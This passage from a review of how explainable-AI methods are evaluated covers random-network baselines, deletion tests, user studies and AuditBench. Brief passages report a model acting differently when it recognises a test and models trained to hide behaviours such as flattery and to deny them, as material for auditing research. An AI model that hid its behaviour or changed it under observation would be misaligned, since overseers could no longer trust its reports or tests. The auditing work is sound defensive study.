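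A standard correction for running many tests would remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss as luck. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, so a classifier can learn to detect sentiment in the activations even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Other researchers have reported that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits also produce plausible results on random networks.

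*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of 20 random copies, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% limit. The comparison takes little compute, but it only shows that the result depends on training, so thousands of contradictory explanations could all pass it.

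### Whether a purpose would choose between explanations

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The score of an explanation *e* is then

L(*e*) = the average, over the questions *q*, of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Once researchers have fixed these choices, which explanations score best is a matter of fact. Several may still tie. Narrowing the purpose doesn't break a tie between explanations that answer every question correctly, because removing questions can't make any of them wrong. It may even let more explanations in.

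A purpose can help us choose between explanations if it adds questions to which they give different answers. Suppose an engineer wants the "exclusive or" network to also output 1 when both inputs are 1. If she uses procedure 1, she can look for the neurons that compute "not both" and fix their result at 1. Procedure 2 offers no such edit, because fixing the result of either step would give wrong answers for other inputs. If the edit works, she has a good reason to use procedure 1, since it is the more useful explanation. But she hasn't shown that procedure 2 is false, because it could still pass all its own tests.

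Méloux and colleagues suggest that, in practice, people may not need a unique explanation. If two explanations lead to the same successful edit, an engineer can use either. So for much of the work that Google's team recommends, naming a purpose would make the choice between explanations less important, but would not settle which one to choose.

Apparent usefulness still has to be checked against other explanations, as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result shows. The pattern that Anthropic's researchers subtracted might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as the recognition of tests. Removing it could then have caused some of the 8%, instead of revealing what the model would have done anyway. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, but they say researchers should check for it.

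The choice between explanations matters more when people rely on one beyond the cases they tested, because explanations that fit those cases equally well can lead to different predictions about new ones. Gao wants knowledge that will apply to future systems, and Anthropic's team wants to anticipate how training will change its models. Investigators of a cyberattack by an AI system face the same difficulty if one explanation attributes the attack to a confusing instruction and another to something the model learned in training. The developers need to know which is right before they decide what to fix. If the evidence fits both, the investigators should report both.

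## How an explanation can be tested against a purpose

An explanation of a loan model is harder to test than the model itself. A lender can test the model fairly simply by comparing its predictions with what past borrowers did, but nobody has a record of the correct explanation. Researchers can instead measure formal properties of the explanation or see what people do with it, and the two approaches can give different answers.

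### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example with the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Loan officers review refusals with and without explanations, and the lender counts how many mistakes they catch |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task, often without expertise | Volunteers read an explanation of one refusal and predict the model's decision on another application |
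| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts how many inputs each explanation mentions |

An application-grounded test gives the strongest evidence because it measures whether the explanation achieves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive. Having experts do only part of the task saves time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanations with ones written by people. If loan officers caught more mistakes with a colleague's notes than with SHAP values, the lender would know that better explanations were possible.

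For human-grounded tests, they suggest asking people to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change in the input would alter that output. The choice of task can favour one method. For example, volunteers who had read that 7,500 more income would secure the loan could pass the last test by repeating what they had read. Simplified tasks may also be poor guides to real ones. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Buçinca and colleagues that found predicting a model's output had limited value for judging how explanations would perform in real tasks.

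Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate once tests with people have validated the kind of model or property in question. They make exceptions for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Counting inputs, for example, makes sense after someone has shown that people do better with shorter explanations. Without such validation, researchers can spend years improving a number that may have no connection with anything a user does, much as Google's team did with sparse autoencoders.

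### Deleting the most important inputs

Many formal measures concern faithfulness. One common test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the output falls. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 75 publications that propose tests of this general kind.

The lender's neural network, which takes an extra point off low earners who have missed a payment, can serve as an example. It gives the refused applicant −1.75 and the reference applicant 4, so the output to explain is a shortfall of 5.75 points. The test then goes as follows:

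1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attributions. SHAP puts missed payments first, then income, then age.
2. Delete the top input by replacing it with a neutral value, here the reference applicant's.
3. Run the network again and record the shortfall.
4. Delete the next input as well, and continue until none are left.
5. Repeat the procedure with a rival ranking and see which one makes the shortfall drop faster.

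Suppose a rival method ranks the inputs in the opposite order.

| Inputs deleted | Shortfall with SHAP's ranking | Shortfall with the opposite ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| One | 1.75 | 5 |
| Two | 0.75 | 3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

SHAP's ranking does much better, but the test is less useful for checking the exact numbers. Deleting the missed payments removed 4 points, although SHAP attributes only 3.5 to them. They differ because the two inputs share an extra point that disappears as soon as either one changes, and the test counts all of it toward whichever input is deleted first.

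A more serious weakness is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Replacing inputs with the reference applicant's values happens to produce believable applicants. But if the tester deleted inputs by setting them to zero, deleting age would produce an applicant who was zero years old. In a photograph, deletion might leave a grey square where the dog's head was. The network was not trained on such inputs, so a large fall in its output may only show that the input was strange.

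Freiesleben and König make this complaint about explanation methods, many of which also alter inputs. They note that models trained on the same data, and equally accurate on it, can give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. The complaint also applies to the deletion test. If LIME and the test both rely on unfamiliar inputs, they could share an error and seem to confirm each other. Freiesleben and König accept that an engineer debugging a model may want to know how it behaves on such inputs. Some researchers retrain the model as part of the test, which can make the altered inputs familiar, but the result then describes a different model from the one used to refuse the loan.

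### Twelve properties and 41 groups of measures

Faithfulness is only one thing a developer might measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the refusal.

| Property | What to check |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation matches what the network computes |
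| Completeness | How much of the network's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether an identical application gets an identical explanation |
| Continuity | Whether a very similar application gets a similar one |
| Contrastivity | Whether it shows why the result was a refusal rather than an approval |
| Covariate complexity | Whether it uses terms that people understand, such as income |
| Compactness | How short it is |
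| Composition | Whether its format and order are clear |
| Confidence | Whether it includes a measure of certainty |
| Context | Whether it suits the applicant's needs |
| Coherence | Whether it fits what people already believe about lending |
| Controllability | Whether the applicant can adjust it or ask for more |

Nauta and colleagues insist on separating correctness from coherence. When an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie with the explanation method or with the model, and inspecting the explanation more closely won't show which. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model's asthma rule, for example, would have scored badly on coherence, although it was what the hospital needed. It is also easy to mistake an explanation that looks right for a correct one. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an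 edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model.

Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics that need no human participants from 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups. Their framework, VXAI, sorts these groups by the kind of explanation they suit and by how much they interfere with the model or its data. Some metrics use only the explanation, others alter the inputs or the model, and a few need specially built data.

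The framework also sorts the groups by seven desirable properties. Explanations should be concise, plausible, available for every case, faithful, similar for similar cases, stable when repeated and quick to compute. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness, while only one measures speed.

None of the seven properties corresponds to what Nauta and colleagues call context, which is how well an explanation fits a user's needs. Dembinsky and colleagues say that some properties from earlier lists don't translate directly into measures that can be used without people. The closest match to context is a group of measures called "actionability", which comes from seven publications and applies to examples such as counterfactuals. A developer could therefore report good results on all seven properties without showing that the explanation serves anyone's purpose. Few of the measures have a threshold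 for a good result, so it may also be unclear what counts as one.

### Why there is usually no right answer

Machine-learning researchers call the known right answers in a test the ground truth. Dembinsky and colleagues write that having the ground truth for an explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what people wanted to learn from the explanation.

Complete knowledge of the model may not be enough either. Anyone can read the lender's original formula, but age's contribution also depends on the choice of reference applicant. The formula doesn't determine that choice, though a stated purpose can.

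Some researchers test explanations against a ground truth they create themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that propose tests on annotated or artificial data, the largest of their 41 groups. Annotations may not match what the model uses, however. People marking the words that show a message is about atheism won't mark "Posting", so a method that correctly reported the model's reliance on that word would lose points. Another twelve publications use models simple enough for the researchers to know how they work, but a method that succeeds on these may still fail on a large network.

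Freiesleben and König think that much of the field has avoided the problem. They criticize benchmarks they call advertisement space, in which researchers define a formal property, design a method to do well on it, and then use that property to score methods designed for something else.

A test of an explanation method would start from the method's purpose. If the method is for learning about the process that produced the data, researchers can simulate a process they already understand and see how closely the method recovers it. For a loan applicant who wants to reapply, the test would be whether making the recommended change gets her the loan. To test explanations meant for engineers, the lender could plant a pattern in a model, such as an extra point for low earners with missed payments, so that it knows the right answer, and then count how many engineers find the pattern.

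### Identifying what a program is trying to do

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could identify a program's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. The study used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by giving it rewards, to train four programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for dying quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the program's behaviour, then picked its goal from the four. The correct answer was the goal the program had been rewarded for in training.

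The 100 participants each answered four questions for every explanation method, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would produce 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants' rating of how well they understood it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program playing on from a similar position | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
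| Sentence describing its next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the videos, and even then their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the reward summaries, accuracy was 50.5% for the program whose goal was to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, and close to chance for the others. With 400 answers, guessing could easily have produced the results for the two remaining methods. The saliency maps seem to have misled people, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

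Participants could not tell which explanations helped them. They rated the sentences almost as highly as the videos and gave the lowest ratings to the method with the second-best results. When they were very confident about an answer based on a sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

The experiment is a good model for testing explanations against a purpose, but its ranking of the methods is less reliable. The sentences and saliency maps explain a single move, so they were at a disadvantage in a test about long-term goals. Towers had helped develop the two methods that did best. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would add attention checks if they ran the survey again. The participants also came from a crowdsourcing site, whereas the purpose Towers and colleagues had in mind was debugging, which engineers usually do.

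### Explanations that say nothing

If people can't judge whether an explanation has helped them, they might like an empty one as much as a useful one. Researchers call empty explanations placebic. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information people can reuse. Their 108 participants practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as that the move was the most advantageous. The third got actionable ones, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Everyone then solved more puzzles without explanations.

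In the test, people who had received actionable explanations scored 0.129 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, compared with 0.102 for the placebic group and 0.110 for the group with no explanations. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, although the researchers had predicted that any explanation would satisfy people more than none.

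These results are fairly weak. The researchers excluded test attempts that people had abandoned, or that had taken too long or involved too many mistakes, which left 208 of 371 attempts, from 70 people. People who failed to finish a puzzle may have learned little, so excluding their attempts could have affected the comparison. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction doesn't show that the groups were equally satisfied.

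*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same researchers, dealt with some of these problems. In the study, 189 people, in three groups of 63, chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best answer. The placebic explanations added little beyond the fact that this age would bring in the most money. The actionable ones gave a reason, for instance that someone who will live a long time should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test cases without help.

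| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations again beat placebic ones, and their advantage over no explanation was again not quite significant. That advantage was significant for the bonuses participants earned, which depended on how close each answer was. This time the researchers also tested whether participants were equally satisfied with the placebic and actionable assistants, and found that they were, counting any difference within half a point on a seven-point scale as equivalent. The researchers could not establish either a difference or an equivalence in how much participants thought the explanations had helped them.

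A satisfaction survey could easily have missed whether people learned anything from an explanation. The studies provide less evidence about explanation methods, because the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and the explanations covered chess and pensions rather than how a trained model works. For a lender, the most useful lesson is to include a comparison group. If applicants like its letters, the lender should check whether they would have liked a letter that explained nothing just as much.

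### Which properties matter for which use

Few developers can run an experiment for every use of an explanation, so it would help to know which formal properties matter most for each use. Liao, Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investing experience to rate the importance of twelve criteria. Each expert rated them for one of five applications, including loan decisions, and the investors rated them for an AI investment adviser. The table gives the two groups' combined average ratings, out of 5, for four of the criteria.

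| Use | Faithful | Easy to understand | Stable for similar cases | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 4.06 | 3.45 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 3.34 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.72 | 4.09 | 3.76 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.27 | 4.04 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 3.97 | 4.28 |

According to these ratings, auditors need completeness much more than decision-makers do and can tolerate explanations that are harder to understand. The experts' ratings varied significantly with the use but not with the application, which supports starting from a purpose instead of an industry. Both groups also gave high ratings to disclosing an explanation's limitations and the AI's uncertainty, which few existing methods do. They disagreed about tailoring explanations to the individual, which the investors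 considered important for several uses and the experts ranked near the bottom.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights, so that which explanation scores better depends on the use. In an invented example, a short letter scores 0.9 for being easy to understand and 0.4 for completeness, and a full table of contributions scores 0.5 and 0.8. For making a decision, the letter gets 0.9 × 4.07 + 0.4 × 3.34 = 5.00 and the table gets 4.71. For an audit, the table scores higher, with 5.22 against the letter's 4.95.

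This calculation needs scores on a common scale, which researchers mostly don't have. A weighted sum also lets one strength make up for any weakness, so a false letter could score well by being very easy to read. It would be safer to require a minimum level of faithfulness before adding up the scores. The weights are also opinions from a small sample, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, and the results on satisfaction give reason to doubt that people know which properties would help them.

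### Judging explanations by what people do

Two papers from 2026 propose judging explanations by the actions they support. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or computer science courses. They used the interviews to create a catalogue linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, both within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist.

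The catalogue is meant to make developers write down, before a test, which piece of information should lead to which action. Afterwards, they check whether users acted as predicted. For example, a lender might predict that applicants whose letter mentions two missed payments will check them against their bank statements. If hardly anyone does, the letter has failed at that purpose, even if people say it is clear.

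The remaining actions are changes of mind. One doctor said that seeing the variables behind a recommendation would increase their trust in the system. If greater trust counts as a successful action, a placebic explanation might succeed too. The catalogue also records what people said they would do with a non-interactive mock-up, and it doesn't show whether those actions would have been good. A test would still need a standard for judging the result, such as whether the patient got the right dose.

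*From Plausible to Actionable* applies the idea to language models' explanations of themselves. It argues that these explanations are very plausible and potentially useful for action, but that their faithfulness is doubtful. One reason for doubt is that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without special access to how that process works. Another is that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

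Explanations are also difficult to check. The usual tests remove the words that the explanation identifies as important to see whether the model's answer changes. But language models sometimes still label a film review positive or negative after every word of praise or criticism has been removed. They may also change their answer because of a missing comma, give different answers to the same text on different runs, or refuse to answer when a text has many words missing. A tester who ran the deletion test only once could mistake any of these for evidence about the explanation.

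The paper holds that explanations should be useful for action as well as faithful, since acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe. But it also suggests treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. For instance, a model could present the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. These two positions are consistent only if they apply to explanations with different purposes. A doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis against the patient's records, whatever happened inside the model, but a loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a faithful account of what the decision depended on.

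The paper reports no experiment, but it recommends comparing people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without self-explanations. Such a test should include cases where the model is wrong, because studies the paper cites found that people are often persuaded by a model's explanation even then. An explanation that helps people when the model is right could therefore do harm when the model is wrong.

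### When a test without people is enough

Freiesleben and König call it a misconception that every new method needs an experiment with people. They distinguish the question of what counts as an explanation of something from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person. Only the second question calls for experiments with people. The first requires conceptual and mathematical work, which has to come early because the number of possible explanations is unlimited and nobody could test them all on volunteers.

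Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments for automatic tests. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts more faithful ones at a disadvantage. Small changes in a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many for volunteers to review.

Freiesleben and König's reply holds when the claim is about the model or a well-defined quantity, such as SHAP values. Someone who invents a faster way to estimate SHAP values can compare the estimates with exact values on a model with few inputs. The reply also holds when earlier experiments have tested the same type of explanation with people, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition for formal measures. Those experiments should have tested the explanations for a similar purpose, though. Evidence that feature attributions help engineers find bugs doesn't show that they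 help applicants contest a refusal.

In the SHAP case, the comparison shows that the new method is faster and accurate, but not that SHAP values are useful to anyone. Counterfactuals need both kinds of test. The lender can check by computer that an extra 7,500 in income would change the decision, but it would have to follow up with the applicants who received its letters before claiming that the letters help people get loans.

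## Whether taxonomies have changed how methods are evaluated

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to report, among other things, at which of the three levels they tested their explanations and which features of the task and the method mattered. If many researchers did so, the share of papers that test explanations with people might have risen after 2017. Papers that use a taxonomy might also test differently from papers that don't, or someone might have built benchmarks and software around a taxonomy's categories. A rise over time would be weak evidence of a taxonomy's influence, because much else changed in the field in the same years. Comparing papers that use a taxonomy with papers that don't would be better evidence, although researchers who already plan to test with people may be more likely to cite work that recommends it.

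Taxonomies of methods and taxonomies of evaluation could have had different effects. Calling a method "local" or "post-hoc" gives a researcher little idea of what to test. Classifying it by its output helps more, because many formal measures suit only certain kinds of explanation, as Nauta and colleagues found. For example, researchers can test feature attributions by deleting inputs, and counterfactuals by measuring how much the input has to change. Classifying by output narrows the choice of measure but doesn't show whether the measure matters to the people who receive the explanation. The researchers who counted evaluations did not record which papers used a taxonomy of methods, so nearly all the evidence concerns taxonomies of evaluation.

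### Counts of testing with people

The earliest count is in *Explainable AI* (2017), for which Miller, Howe and Sonenberg went through the 23 articles on a reading list for a workshop on the subject. They left out one article from cognitive science and five they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, four had evaluated their explanations with data from studies of human behaviour, ten had not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Miller and colleagues call the exercise illustrative and do not claim to have covered the field.

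Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% supported their method only with a few examples that looked convincing. About 58% evaluated it quantitatively, and 22% ran a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of those user studies, so about 5% of all the papers tested a method with the kind of people who might use it at work.

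The trend by year starts in 2016 because the sample has only eight papers from 2014 and 2015. From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers that relied only on anecdotes fell, and the share with measurements rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%, even after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper appeared in 2017, although three years may be too short for a proposal to affect published work.

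The increase in measurement is also limited, because most of the papers that measured anything covered only one or two of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties. Seventy-three papers covered exactly one, often coherence, which is how well an explanation fits what people already believe, not whether it is correct.

The most quoted figure for how often explainable AI is tested with people comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview", read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 reported tests with people. These were 54% of the relevant papers they read and 0.7% of all the papers they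 found.

Suh and colleagues also cite Miller and colleagues as finding that none of the 23 articles included tests with people, but Miller's table lists four that did.

In the most recent count, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers. It classified 11% as claiming to have run a user study and 56% as claiming to have tested faithfulness. The share claiming a user study ranged only from 8.6% to 11.4% across the six conferences they covered.

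| Count | Papers | How the researchers chose them | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 | A workshop's reading list, without reviews and position papers | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Papers introducing methods at twelve conferences | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues, all papers found | 18,254 | Database search | At least 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues, relevant papers read | 237 | Phrases about human involvement in the title or abstract | 54% |
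| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Three machine-learning conference series | 11% |

### Why the figures differ so much

The 0.7% is a lower bound, because Suh and colleagues did not look inside the 18,001 papers that failed their filter and the figure counts them all as untested. To pass, a title or abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" almost directly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract reported a "user study" would have failed unless it also used one of the accepted phrases. A paper that described its tests only in the main text would also have failed.

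The result depends almost entirely on those unread papers. If one in ten of them had tested with people, the overall share would be 10.6%, fifteen times the published figure. Suh and colleagues accept that their search may be inaccurate, but say that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also say that some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a broad test with people. They think these papers are few but have not counted them.

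The 54% overstates how often the field tests explanations with people, since it covers only papers that advertised some human involvement. It is more useful for checking what those papers meant by human involvement. Nearly half had not tested their explanations with anyone. Some had used human feedback only to train a model, and others had compared their results with labels people had made earlier.

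Nauta and colleagues' 22% and Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% are easier to compare, but they don't show that user testing has halved. Nauta's team read the papers themselves, included only those that introduced a method, and covered conferences on vision, language and web search as well as machine learning. When Moshkovitz's team ran their procedure on smaller samples from a vision conference and a language conference in 2025, about 19% and 20% of the papers claimed user studies, close to Nauta's figure. The difference may therefore come mostly from the choice of conferences, though neither count suggests that user testing has increased.

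The number of user studies has grown, even if their share has not. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 82 suitable papers, 80 of them from 2019 or later. But publications of every kind on explainable AI multiplied in those years, so this growth doesn't show that researchers had become more inclined to run user studies.

All of these counts include poor studies as well as good ones. Of Suh's 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or which of two they preferred when one was plainly bad. Shymanski and colleagues likewise write that most studies in the field are simple surveys comparing a new kind of explanation with no explanation. So the share of papers that test explanations with people is at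 least 0.7%, but the share that test whether explanations serve a purpose may be lower.

### Papers that cite the critique

Of the 253 papers Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited Miller and colleagues' critique, which said the field needs more human testing. Six of the 11 (55%) had tested with people, compared with 54% of the other relevant papers. On this evidence, reading the critique made no difference to whether researchers tested with people.

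The evidence is very limited, however, because only eleven papers cite the critique, and the true rate among such papers could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. The sample of 253 also included only papers that mentioned human involvement. If the critique had persuaded some researchers to run a study and mention it in their abstract, their papers would have been more likely to enter the sample, and a comparison within the sample would miss that effect.

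Miller's paper is also a critique rather than a taxonomy. To find out whether Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of testing had any influence, someone could compare papers from the same conference and year that do and don't cite their work, checking whether each paper tested its explanations for their stated purpose. None of these counts includes that comparison.

### The table of tasks and methods

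Doshi-Velez and Kim's most ambitious proposal was the large table that would record how well each method helps people with each real task. They had hoped to use the full table to find a few underlying factors, such as the user's expertise, that make some tasks alike in the explanations they need. Nobody appears to have built the table in that form. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) discusses the idea but proposes asking for those factors first and using them to design the method. This avoids having to fill in the table, but it also gives up the data that would show whether they are the right factors.

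Some researchers have filled in small parts of such a table. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested feature-attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three scenarios taken from real uses. How much each method helped people understand the AI system varied widely between scenarios. A single overall ranking would therefore have been misleading, which supports the reasoning behind the table. Filling in the whole table would take many more participants, since these three rows alone needed more than a thousand.

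*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) uses an algorithm in place of human participants. The algorithm is trained to carry out a task using explanations, which helps identify the methods that look promising for that task. A lender could use this to check whether an explanation contains enough information to answer an applicant's question, but the algorithm's success would not show that applicants could find the answer too.

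The closest thing to a large table comes from AI safety research. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting them. They instilled each of 14 behaviours in four ways. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses named the behaviour.

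The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9% when it could also read conversations produced by Petri, an automated testing program. But the results for two of the behaviours went in opposite directions.

| Hidden behaviour | Successful runs with chat alone (of 64) | Successful runs with Petri's conversations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 | 41 |
| A behaviour concerning animal welfare | 60 | 37 |

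Someone who saw only the averages would discard Petri, the better tool for finding the first behaviour. A table with separate rows prevents that mistake.

The results are less encouraging for methods that examine a model's internals. The best tool, which reached 58.0%, used a second language model to write varied prompts, without using the activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models, but sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any group. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced relevant evidence in isolated tests but failed to help the agent, which sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A formal measure of an explanation's quality could similarly mislead researchers about whether the explanation helps in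 practice.

Unlike the proposed table, AuditBench covers only one purpose, finding a hidden behaviour, and its user is an AI agent. Human auditors might do better or worse with the same tools.

### What toolkits and benchmarks measure

The software that researchers use to evaluate explanations mostly measures formal properties. Quantus, one of the largest collections, has more than 30 metrics. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports a comparison of toolkits in which Quantus covered six of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties, more than any other toolkit. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, another review, by Le and colleagues, used the same twelve properties to classify 86 metrics from 17 toolkits.

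One of the twelve properties, context, concerns the user's needs, but researchers have few automatic ways to measure it. Nauta and colleagues list one method that estimates how hard it would be for someone to act on a counterfactual explanation and another that simulates users doing a task. For each, they cite two of the 361 papers they reviewed.

*EXACT* (2024) criticises the toolkits on different grounds, arguing that measures of robustness and faithfulness can give high scores to explanations that mark the wrong inputs as important. Its example is a suppressor, an input that has no connection with the outcome but helps a model cancel out noise in another input, much as a recording of an empty room can help to clean up a recording of speech. *EXACT* instead provides artificial datasets whose important inputs are known in advance. These suit someone who wants to learn which inputs are related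 to an outcome, but would suit an auditor less well, because the auditor may need to know that a model depends on a suppressor.

Researchers have also proposed benchmarks based on what explanations are for. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue for a benchmark that measures how well and how quickly explanations help people find faults in text classifiers. They list what it would need but do not provide one. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues still listed standard benchmarks among the field's open problems, and asked what its "Imagenet" would be, referring to the image collection that gave computer vision a common measure of progress.

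People who apply explanation methods may make little use of the existing measures. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in Moshkovitz's survey, 35% had checked explanations with a quantitative metric and 12% had run a user study. Another 24% had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. The survey fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the 44% who said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality may never have learned about the metrics.

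### What reviews in 2026 report

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, compared eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025. They found that researchers mostly use formal measures and that tests with people remain underrepresented. But one of the surveys, by Mohseni and colleagues, found that measures of how well people and AI perform tasks together dominate the evaluation literature. The difference may depend on which venues are counted, because Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, and they left those conferences out of their own count.

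Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who introduces a metric should fill in a standard card stating the property the metric measures, the level of testing in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, the known failures, and how a method could score well without being any better. For the deletion test, they warn that a method could score well by picking inputs whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. The card would discourage people from drawing conclusions about users from a purely technical measure. But it has no field for who will receive the explanation or what they will do with it, and Gipiškis and Kurasova are still looking for conferences to adopt it. Stating the level of testing is evidently not yet routine, nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to do so.

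Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, also finds that formal measures dominate and that researchers neglect tests with people, which he considers the most important kind of evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that researchers treat the three levels as separate. The main condition of the third level is that tests with people should come first. Researchers who keep the level's name but forget this condition can present an unsupported measure as a recognised form of evaluation. In this way, the taxonomy may even have made it easier to avoid testing with people.

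### New vocabulary or new tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms have spread. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents their three levels as the systematic way to evaluate explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) calls one step of its design process "Human-Grounded Evaluation". In that step, 166 online shoppers compared new explanations of suspected fake reviews with those from an older method that highlights words, and rated both on several qualities.

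In another study that Stefanowski describes under the same heading, 148 surveys asked people to choose the best of several highlighted pictures explaining how a network had recognised an animal. One method scored 1,045 points, against 763 and 643, but the points measure which pictures people liked rather than what the pictures helped them do. Choosing between explanations is one of the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, so both studies use the term correctly. The term covers opinion polls as well as tests of performance, and researchers can use it without saying what their explanations are for.

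Some of the vocabulary has also lost detail in use. Dembinsky and colleagues reduce the three levels to two, evaluation with people and evaluation without, and group experts and laypeople together in the first. This removes the distinction between real users doing a real task and volunteers doing a simplified one, which is the part of the scheme most closely tied to purpose.

The best counterexample is *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which took its two main tests directly from Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy of evaluation. In one, people predicted a model's output from the input, and in the other they predicted how the output would change when the input changed. The study compared five methods, including LIME, on text and tabular data, and collected over 2,100 responses. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with the second test, which is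 evidence against relying on ratings.

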